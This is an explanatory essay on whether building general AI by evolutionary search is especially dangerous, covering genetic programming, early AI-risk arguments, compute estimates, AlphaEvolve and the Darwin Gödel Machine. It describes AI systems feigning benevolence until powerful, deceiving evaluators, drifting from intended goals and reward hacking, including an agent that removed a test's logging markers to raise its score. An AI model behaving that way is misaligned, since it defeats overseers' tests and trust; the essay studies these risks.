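# Safety risks of building general AI by evolutionary search and genetic programming

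## How evolutionary search works and why it has been called dangerous

Evolutionary search is a family of computing methods that generate many candidate solutions to a problem, score them, copy the better ones with changes, and repeat the process. Engineers have used these methods to produce robot controllers, mathematical formulas and credit-scoring models. The methods are modeled on biological evolution. Because biological evolution produced human intelligence, some researchers have hoped that an artificial version could one day produce general AI, meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

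Since the early 2000s, a few writers on AI risk have argued that evolutionary search would be an especially dangerous way to build general AI. They point out that it selects systems only for how they behave on the tests. A system produced this way might pursue a goal its makers never intended, behave well only while being scored, or spread copies of itself. Its makers might also be unable to discover any of this by reading its code. How much of the argument holds depends partly on how the search works.

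### The loop

Every version of evolutionary search repeatedly varies, scores and copies candidates. A run usually begins with a population of random candidates, most of them useless.

A fitness function is the rule for scoring candidates. The evaluator applies this rule and can be a program that compares outputs with known answers, a physics simulation that tests how well a robot walks, or a person. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes systems in which people breed candidates directly. These systems are hard to run at scale because people tire of the monotonous task.

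Candidates with better scores then get a larger share of the next generation, though in many systems mediocre candidates still have some chance of being selected. New candidates come from mutation, which alters a randomly chosen part of one parent, or from crossover, which combines parts of two. The tutorial *Genetic Programming* (2011) also lists reproduction, which copies a candidate into the next generation unchanged. The loop runs until some candidate scores well enough or the computing budget runs out. According to the teaching page *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, real runs usually have populations of thousands or millions.

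Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so nobody has to know how the candidates work. This is the method's great attraction, because people can use it on problems they cannot solve by hand, provided they can recognise a good answer. It is also the source of the safety concern, because any property that does not affect the score has no effect on which candidates survive.

The main variants of evolutionary search differ in what they vary and in where the variations come from. In genetic programming, each candidate solution is a computer program, which is tested by running it. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* contrasts this with the older genetic algorithm, whose candidates are fixed-length strings of characters that encode a solution. Neuroevolution evolves neural networks, the systems of simple, connected numerical units behind most current AI, by varying their connection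 strengths (the weights), their structure, or both.

Evolution strategies adjust a single long list of numbers, often a neural network's weights. The algorithm adds random noise to many copies of the list, scores each copy, and shifts the original toward the noise that scored best. In LLM-guided evolution, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes the variations, usually as changes to code, so each change is something like an educated guess. Open-ended search aims to keep producing novel candidates and has no fixed final objective.

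These differences matter more to the safety argument than its critics or defenders tend to acknowledge. The objection that mutation is blind is weaker when a language model proposes the changes, and the objection that objectives are badly chosen needs restating for a search with no final objective.

### A worked example

Genetic programming is easiest to follow on a toy problem. Suppose the task is to find a program that computes x² + x + 1. The evaluator has only three correct answers to check against: 1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0, and 3 at x = 1. Fitness is the sum of the absolute errors at those three points, so lower is better and zero is perfect. (*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* uses the same target with a population of four, but measures the error over the whole range from −1 to 1.)

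The system stores each program as a tree. The program x + 1, for instance, has a plus sign at the top and two branches below it, x and 1. Crossover replaces a branch of one tree with a branch from another tree, or with that whole tree.

The two parents in this example are the programs x + 1 and x·x. At the test points, x + 1 returns 0, 1 and 2, for a total error of 2, and x·x returns 1, 0 and 1, for a total error of 3.

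A first crossover replaces the second x in x·x with x + 1, producing the child x(x + 1), which returns 0, 0 and 2. It is wrong by 1 at every test point, so its error is 3, which is worse than one parent and the same as the other. A rule that kept only the best-scoring candidate would discard it, which is one reason to give mediocre candidates some chance to reproduce.

A second crossover replaces the x in x + 1 with that child, giving x(x + 1) + 1, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so two random-looking edits have produced the right formula without anyone working it out.

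A competing program, x² + x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x + 1), also gets a perfect score of zero, because one factor in the last term is zero at each of the three test points. At x = 2, the extra term equals 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, so the program returns 13 instead of 7. At x = 10, it returns 1,101 instead of 111.

The rival is one more crossover away from the correct program, though it looks contrived. It simplifies to x³ + x² + 1, or x·x·(x + 1) + 1. Crossover can produce this by replacing the first x in the correct program with the original parent x·x.

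| Program | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Total error | x = 2 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 7 |
| x + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x·x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x(x + 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| x(x + 1) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| x·x·(x + 1) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 |

The bottom two rows have the same score, so a selection rule that uses only the score gives them the same chance of producing offspring. Ranking programs by test score can also reverse their order of accuracy outside the tests. The program x(x + 1) ties for the worst score in the table, but it is off by only 1 at x = 2, as it is everywhere. The program with the perfect score is off by 6 at x = 2, and its error grows without limit as x increases.

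More tests help, and adding x = 2 to the list exposes this particular rival, but no finite list of test points can rule out every wrong answer. For any list, the product of (x − t) over all test points t is zero at every point on the list, so adding that product, or any multiple of it, to the right answer leaves the score perfect. With hundreds of test points, however, the product has hundreds of factors, and a search that proceeds by small random edits is very unlikely to find it.

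Conditional branches give an evolved program a simpler way to pass its tests and still fail on other inputs. The sample program in *Genetic Programming* contains an instruction to compute one thing if x exceeds 15.43 and another otherwise. A program with a branch like that could match the target at every value between −1 and 1 and do anything above 15.43. No test inside that range would execute the code for values above 15.43.

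Any method that fits a program or a network to a finite set of examples leaves the same gap. This includes gradient training, the standard way to build neural networks, which adjusts the weights in the direction that calculus shows will reduce the error. Critics of evolutionary search add a claim about what fills the gap when the evolved program is intelligent.

### The claim in its first sources

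Most of the argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His standard was "Friendly AI", an AI with benevolent motivations that reliably stay stable as it improves itself.

The fullest early version of this argument is in Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, under the heading "Evolution is Not Safe". It imagines someone who copies an AI many times, mutates the copies blindly, and keeps the ones that play the best chess. This process preserves only the features of the original that help at chess. A mutation that wrecks the AI's goodwill, or its ability to think about anything else, does not hurt its chess, and counts as an improvement if it also frees up some computing power.

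This kind of selection preserves a feature only if the tournament includes tests that bear on it. For behaviour that should depend on context, the tests must cover many different contexts, and Yudkowsky doubted that any set of tests could cover as wide a range as the real world does.

The text is less absolute than its heading. Yudkowsky could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, but he described precautions for directed evolution, in which someone runs the tournament on purpose. The project would start from a sound goal system and protect it from mutation, evolve the other components separately, include tests that discriminate on friendliness, make survival depend entirely on task performance, and screen mutations as early as possible. He wrote that a project that did all of this "would probably work out okay", but he still advised against it.

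Yudkowsky also allowed that mutations could be guided by intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats natural evolution as the limiting case of design-and-test in which no intelligence goes into each change. In its example, an AI has 1,000 units of computing power to use on improving itself, and testing a change takes 10. The AI could put 990 units of thought into a single change, put 90 units into each of ten changes, or test a hundred blind mutations without any thought. Yudkowsky expected the balance to move toward thought as an AI matured, with near-blind evolution left as a tool for "infant AIs".

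LLM-guided evolution falls somewhere in the middle of that range, with many candidates and some thought behind each. A good part of the 2001 argument depends on mutations being blind. It holds that blind mutations are dangerous because nothing foresees the damage they do to a goal, and one remedy it proposes is for the AIs to screen mutations before anyone adopts them. The 2001 text gives no evidence about whether a language model that writes code changes would notice such damage in practice.

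Three years later, Yudkowsky made the claim more briefly, in a single line of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper is mainly about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, ought to aim at. It also lists ways to wipe out the human species, which it presents as an easier problem than building a friendly AI. One is to design a self-modifying system that "does not maintain an invariant optimization target". An invariant target is a goal that stays exactly the same through every rewrite of the system's code. Directed evolution is the paper's only example of a system without one.

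The paper says nothing else explicitly about evolution and gives no supporting argument. Two other items on the list fit evolutionary search fairly well: trying possible designs to find ones that work, without necessarily understanding why, and brute force, which relies on growing computing power instead of technical brilliance.

Yudkowsky gave the reasoning in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He objects to evolving code, which he calls "evolutionary programming", because the process is random and does not precisely preserve the target in the code it generates. He argues that the resulting code does what the user asked for most of the time in the circumstances tested, but "may also do something else on the side". The rival polynomial closely fits this description because it is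 right at the tested points but has an unrequested cubic term.

The chapter therefore concludes that the method is "intrinsically unsuited to the demands of Friendly AI". The word "intrinsically" assumes that an advanced AI would rewrite itself repeatedly and that its goal would have to survive every rewrite. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute paper, that an AI might need to make a million code changes in a row without any of them having catastrophic effects.

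Even small error rates would matter over many changes. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, the goal would survive a million changes about 37% of the time. If the chance were one in 100,000, the goal would survive a million changes only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The calculation assumes that nothing repairs the damage, but selection repairs some of it, because a candidate that loses a tested trait scores badly and leaves few descendants. The figures therefore apply only to the part of the goal that the tests miss. The size of that part depends on the tests and the system, and cannot be derived from the calculation.

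The 2010 paper also claims that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would end up with values that maximise their reproductive fitness, and would rather spend resources on reproducing than on supporting human beings. For this it cites a 2004 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on selection among software minds. It adds that such AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, because being destroyed before then would stop them from reaching their goals.

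The charge about reproduction is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky had written nine years earlier. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls it a mistake to suppose that the word "evolution" automatically gives an AI an instinct for self-preservation and a desire to reproduce. In its example, an AI evolved through chess tournaments would acquire an instinct for preserving pawns, which come under threat in every game, but not for protecting its own memory or code, which nothing threatens except a lost game. Even an explicit wish to reproduce would tend to turn into a plain drive to win over the generations, because the AIs become parents only by winning and the wish adds nothing to their play.

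### Breeders and ecosystems

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different kinds of selection. *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, provides useful terms for the difference. It defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

In breeder selection, humans set the criteria and control which systems get copied, as in the chess tournament. In ecosystem selection, nobody sets the criteria, and systems spread through an open environment because they are good at spreading. The reproduction-minded AIs of the 2010 paper make much more sense under ecosystem selection, since a system that puts its resources into making copies will, other things equal, leave more of them.

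Researchers disagree about how much human control of copying protects people. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong too, while *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents.

### Six claims in one

The statement "evolving AI is dangerous" combines at least six claims. Each rests on a different kind of evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

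1. Evolutionary search can reach general AI. Oddly, the critics were not sure of this. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* judges evolution an ineffective way to build AI, and worries about it mainly because the idea was so popular among academics that an evolutionary project might get ten times the funding and hardware of its nearest rival.

2. Candidates reach high scores in ways their designers did not intend. Experiments can check this directly, with one blind spot. In evolutionary robotics the simulated world usually contains only walls and the objects that the task needs, so, as Lehman observes, harmful side effects are often impossible by definition. An evolved robot that has never broken anything may never have had anything to break.

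3. The system does not keep the intended goal. Researchers use "learned goal" for what a system in fact pursues, which may differ from what its makers selected it for. A system can earn every point of its score honestly and still have a learned goal that leads somewhere else once conditions change.

4. Selection favours deceiving the evaluator. This asks for more than a wrong goal. The system has to act one way under test and another way elsewhere, and that difference has to help it get copied or at least not hurt.

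5. Traits that promote self-copying appear. Given the chess example, evidence from breeder selection and evidence from ecosystem selection may well point in opposite directions here.

6. Nobody can inspect the result. Random edits do not produce tidy or commented code, and an auditor may find it close to impossible to work out why an evolved system makes the decisions it does.

The claims also interact. A system that has a wrong goal and doesn't tend to hide it will probably fail a test eventually, and its makers can then add that test to the fitness function and run the search again. This remedy fails if the system is deceptive, because passing the tests is no longer good evidence about its goal. The makers would then naturally turn to inspecting the system itself, so the claim about opacity matters most where the claim about deception holds. Self-copying affects how much harm a mistake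 does, since people have time to find the flaw in a system that stays on one machine.

The stakes of the other safety questions depend on whether evolution can produce general AI, but those questions arise either way. An evolved credit-scoring formula, for example, can do something besides score credit without being remotely intelligent.

### Dangerous, or more dangerous than the alternatives

Even if all six claims were true, they would show only that evolved general AI is dangerous. Showing that evolution is an especially dangerous way to build general AI requires a comparison with other methods, and the early sources compare evolution with things that did not exist at the time.

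*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) compares directed evolution with a "seed AI" that understands its own code and improves itself deliberately. It allows that directed evolution might work but calls it "substantially less safe than self-modification" of that sort. The 2008 chapter uses a broader standard: whether a technique could carry a goal precisely through every cycle of self-improvement. Evolved code does not meet this standard, but the same paragraph also criticizes neural networks, because their users have no idea how they make their decisions. The chapter's main concern was a world with a catalogue of mature, powerful AI techniques that combine readily into unfriendly AI but can't be used to build friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. It likened this to the Y2K problem, the expensive failure of early programmers to foresee that software would need to handle dates after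 1999.

Nobody has built an AI whose goal provably stays the same as it improves itself. The practical alternative to evolving an AI is gradient training, which produced the leading systems of 2026. Like evolution, gradient training works from finite tests, and it produces the kind of network that the 2008 chapter called opaque. Developers choosing a method and funders choosing a project therefore need to know whether evolutionary search is worse than gradient training at keeping a goal, discouraging deception, and producing something a person can inspect. These early sources barely made that comparison. If evolutionary search is no worse, discouraging work on it would mostly move researchers from one hazardous method to another.

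## Could evolutionary search produce general AI?

If evolutionary search can't produce general AI, most of the worry about evolved general AI goes away. The best reason to think it can is that biological evolution produced general intelligence without a designer who understood intelligence, so a computer running a similar search for long enough might produce it too.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that since a blind process found a design for intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and human engineers will probably solve it somehow. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to run a comparable evolutionary search from the beginning. Only the second argument concerns evolution as a way to build AI. The first would be equally well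 supported if engineers reached general AI by gradient training. Both assume that intelligence did not need extraordinary luck to evolve.

### The cost of running evolution again

Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary search. Scoring a candidate mind requires running it, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms. They left out evolution before nervous systems, because an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't have to reinvent cell chemistry.

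About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than evolution did. Every second, it has to simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ seconds of a single neuron's activity. The number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second is very uncertain. A simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations, the most detailed models take around 10¹⁰, and models that lump neurons together might take as few as one per neuron. The requirement is therefore between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the low end, but their inputs imply 10³⁴.) Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they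 wrote, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Engineers could presumably search for intelligence more efficiently than nature did. Intelligence uses energy and delays an animal's maturity, so natural selection often doesn't favour it, and much selection goes into other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought the possible efficiency gains were large, but wrote that, for all anyone knew, they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

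The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a physically realistic environment, which natural evolution didn't have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubted this would matter much. They expected an artificial world to work better than a copy of the natural one, since its designers could make it reward abstract reasoning over quick reactions.

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that animal nervous systems have performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. This "evolution anchor" was one of the report's six biological yardsticks for the computation needed to train such an AI. The report assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any one moment, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm, and that together they performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Cotra multiplied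 that rate by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first animals with neurons evolved.

That is close to the corrected low end of the earlier estimate, since a one-year run (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds) at 10³⁴ operations per second takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) objects that Cotra's number also omits the cost of simulating the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed the criticisms of the anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and tried a different estimate based on thermodynamics.

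For comparison, Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the largest training run with a public estimate was that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶. Dividing one by the other gives

10⁴¹ ÷ (9.4 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴.

Rerunning evolution would take as much computation as roughly 110 trillion such training runs, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for one, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The comparison may slightly understate the size of current training runs, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. But even if an unlisted run were ten times larger, rerunning evolution would still take as much computation as about 11 trillion runs of that size.

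Our World in Data also estimates that training computation has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ operations after about 22 years. The table shows how this time changes with the reductions in computation that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible.

| Savings over nature | Operations needed | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training | Years of growth at 4.3-fold |
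|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ | 110 trillion | 22 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 1.1 billion | 14 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 11,000 | 6 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10¹⁶ | far below 1 | 0 |

The K computer could have done the work in the bottom row in one second. Nobody evolved general AI on it, so savings of that size are evidently not easy to find. The savings assumed in the rows above are harder to rule out, and the difference between 22 years and 6 depends entirely on how efficient the search is. Anyone who cites 10⁴¹ as proof that evolution is hopeless, or that it will eventually succeed, is relying on an unstated guess about those savings.

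### How lucky was evolution?

All of these figures assume that one run of evolution would be enough. But observers would find that evolution had produced their ancestors whether intelligence arises on almost every planet with life or on only one in every 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect. Observers exist only where the process succeeded, so they can't infer from their own existence how often it fails. If it nearly always fails, a reliable rerun would have to simulate a vast number of planets and would need correspondingly more computation.

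Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position, and Shulman and Bostrom examined the two leading approaches. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour theories on which many observers like them exist. This raises the odds of easy evolution over the lucky-planet theory by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh any biological evidence. Many people find it suspicious that they could learn so much about biology by reasoning alone. The assumption also implies that if one initially gives any chance to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, one must become certain of it.

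Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. The fact that humans evolved is then no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every intelligent being would observe something similar, but the details of how life evolved are still evidence.

Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of humans. The last common ancestor of the two lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Human existence did not require any of this, so it is fair evidence that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extremely hard. It leaves open whether nervous systems themselves were a fluke, since they evolved only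 once, and whether the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was one.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence required. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson model the path to intelligence as a series of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. In the simplest version, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears that early is about 0.8ⁿ. This is an unremarkable 21% for seven steps, but about one in five billion for a hundred.

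The model therefore rules out a long chain of extremely improbable steps. It provides much less information about how improbable each step was, because on planets where a step happened in time, one that would normally take a trillion years looks the same as one that would take ten billion. It does suggest that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. They were more pessimistic about the amount of computation evolutionary search would require.

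Bostrom also objects to such a search on moral grounds. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he warned that simulated creatures might be sentient, so a search resembling natural evolution could create enormous numbers of them, let them suffer, and delete the ones that scored badly. He called this "mind crime" and thought it especially hard to avoid when the aim is humanlike intelligence. The objection is strongest against a rerun of evolution that simulates nervous systems for a billion years, and weaker when the candidates are short programs for multiplying matrices, which are closer to what most evolutionary systems of 2025 and 2026 search over.

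### Why random edits to software rarely help

Evolutionary search could start from computer code and evolve it into increasingly capable software, a more modest project than replaying the history of life. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reviewed the best results in the field and found that, for making software, the method "works in theory but does not work in practice." Engineers had evolved good answers to many optimisation problems, but nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch.

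One proposed explanation for why programs are hard to evolve is that the space of working programs is very large and discrete. Selection works well when a small change to a candidate makes a small change to its score, as with the length of a robot's leg. This is rarely true of programs, where one wrong symbol can stop the code from running.

Evolutionary search needs far fewer tests when partly correct programs score higher. Suppose a program needs one extra line of ten symbols, each with 50 possible values. If every correct symbol improved the score a little, a search could find the symbols one at a time in at most 10 × 50 = 500 tests. If the score stays flat until the entire line is right, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible lines to try. A large population hardly helps, because testing them all at a million per generation would still take about 100 billion generations.

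The toy problem in the previous section avoided the trap because its parents already contained the right pieces, and nearly every combination of those pieces was a working formula that could earn partial credit.

Yampolskiy's second explanation concerns the fitness function, which scores candidate programs. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* notes that the fitness function for a complex product has to consider every possible use, so it may be as complicated as the software itself. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic answered that this only shows that people choose poor fitness functions. The critic pointed to Avida, a virtual world in which small self-copying programs evolve. Experiments there produced complex functions when the scoring was more like biology's. Yampolskiy's reply is that human programmers manage to write complex software to the same requirements.

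That reply has force, but it also shows the weakness. Human programmers propose changes that have a decent chance of working, rather than typing random symbols to see what happens.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model writes the changes

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of existing code, so they can do some of what the human programmer does. In the ten-symbol example, a model with a 1% chance of writing the right line would need about a hundred attempts on average, even though the score doesn't reward partial progress. *Evolution through Large Models*, by Lehman and colleagues, was an early version of this approach. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes that work as using models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

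The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A person starts it off with a description of the problem in ordinary language, a working but usually naive program, and an evaluator that can score any replacement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it draws on some of the better-performing ones.
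2. A language model reads the prompt and writes a modification to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it.
4. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, where they can become parents.

A search that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve also preserves variety. It can keep several "islands", which are populations that evolve mostly separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a long program can survive even if a short one scores higher.

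The results are useful and sometimes new. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* presents new mathematical constructions and mentions that other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

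The method also does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also works with freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In a stricter comparison with matched settings and budgets, it beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

The language model has eased the problem Yampolskiy raised about random edits far more than the one he raised about scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before the search produced valid solutions. A program could check the answers to those problems, but nobody has a comparable evaluator for general intelligence. Without one, AlphaEvolve produces better algorithms for whatever its users can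 already measure.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent edits itself

In AlphaEvolve, the part that proposes changes is separate from the part that evolves. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines them, so it comes closer to the self-improving system that worried the early critics. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) -replaces them with tests, making each change and then running a benchmark to see whether it helped. The work was later presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

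The candidates are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what happens to its output. The starting agent had a bare scaffold with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. Mediocre agents stay in it along with good ones, because a feature that doesn't help now may be useful many generations later.

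Agents with higher benchmark scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected.

The system analyses the parent agent's benchmark logs and proposes one new feature. It then gives the proposal to the parent as a programming task, and the parent creates a new agent by adding the feature to its own code.

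The new agent first attempts ten coding tasks, to check that it can still edit code at all. Only stronger agents go on to more tasks, because running the full benchmark on every agent would cost too much.

A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. The system discards any that fail either test.

Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The tasks in SWE-bench are to fix real problems in existing Python projects, and the team used a version from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Ordinary genetic programming uses populations far larger than 80 candidates, and the difference is a fair measure of how much knowledge the language model contributes to each change.

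The full system significantly outperformed two restricted versions. In one, the starting agent wrote all the modifications, so getting better at coding never made the system better at improving itself. The other had no archive and always built on its most recent version. These results are decent evidence that self-modification and the archive each contribute to the gains.

The best of 80 agents may still owe part of its score to luck, or to features that happen to suit one benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks. The features were better tools for editing files, better management of long inputs, and a step in which the agent reviews alternative solutions. These are fairly ordinary, and a human engineer might well have added any of them.

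The self-improvement is also narrower than the name suggests. The language model's weights never changed. Every agent in the SWE-bench run used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the whole gain of 30 percentage points came from the scaffold. The agents also could not edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

The approach depends on the assumption that an agent with a better benchmark score is also better at modifying itself. This holds as long as the score measures real coding skill, which is not guaranteed. In a related experiment, one agent raised its score by removing the logging markers that the test relied on.

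### The successors of 2026

Later systems address both of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, deals with the choice of parent. An agent can be good at coding tasks and still produce disappointing descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system therefore guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants.

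The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem rather than in a separate evolutionary run.

Hyperagents, also from 2026, goes furthest in what it lets the search alter. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the system can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its gains extend across domains. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, had the same ambition. Hyperagents is the most interesting development for the safety argument because it lets the search change a part that people had previously held fixed. However, it still changes only the software around a language model that someone else trained by gradient descent.

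### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, co-senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, proposed a much bigger plan in 2019. His paper *AI-GAs*, short for "AI-generating algorithms", contrasted two paths to general AI. On the "manual path", researchers discover the necessary components one by one and then try to put them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start simple and learn to produce general AI by itself. Clune cited the existence proof that opened this section, that Darwinian evolution on Earth has already produced general intelligence once.

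Clune's proposal has three "pillars": the algorithm would search for neural network architectures, search for the learning rules those networks use, and generate the environments in which they learn. The outer loop could use evolutionary search or other methods, including gradient-based ones. Clune argued mainly from the history of machine learning, in which learned features and components have repeatedly outperformed hand-designed ones once there was enough computing power. He expected the same to happen to the design of AI as a whole.

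Researchers have made progress on each pillar, mostly with help from language models. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use them to choose learning tasks that people would find interesting. This addresses an old weakness of open-ended search, which can produce endless novelty that nobody cares about. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches over designs for scaffolds rather than networks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* is an attempt to evolve a learnable optimiser, a rule for improving candidate solutions, "from zero". The idea has also attracted companies and investors.

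Nobody has yet combined the three pillars to produce general AI from simple beginnings. The most general systems of 2026 came from gradient training on architectures that people designed, which is much closer to the manual path. Clune's programme now relies on the products of that path, because without a capable language model to write the changes, it would have to return to the random edits Yampolskiy describes.

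Biological evolution is still the only case of an evolutionary process producing a general intelligence. AlphaEvolve shows that evolutionary search can find better algorithms when a trained model proposes them and an evaluator can check them. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors show that evolutionary search can also improve the scaffold around such a model, sometimes by a lot.

The boundary between improving a scaffold and building an AI may not last. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new language models, but left this out mainly because it would take too much computing power. In such a system, evolution would choose among training recipes and gradient training would carry them out. The search would begin from existing models, so it would not have to repeat natural history.

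## High fitness scores reached in unintended ways

Evolutionary search copies any candidate that scores well, including one that scores well only because of a gap in the tests, like the rival polynomial in the first section. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search raises the score without achieving what its designers wanted.

### What a top score is made of

A simple model shows how much of a high score reflects true quality. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designers generate 1,000 candidates at random, see only their scores, and keep the top scorer.

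The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24. The top score therefore averages

3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Quality and error enter the sum in the same way, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, about 2.3. The winner is better than roughly 99 in 100 candidates, but half of its score is luck. A larger search still finds better candidates. With a million candidates, the winner's quality averages 3.4.

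This changes if large errors are more common than high quality. Suppose the error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but has a much heavier tail. An error above 6 then occurs in about one in a thousand candidates, compared with about one in a billion under a bell curve. High quality is as rare as before, so a candidate with a very high score almost certainly has a huge error and unremarkable quality.

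| Error | Candidates | Average top score | Average quality of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Bell curve | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy tail | 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
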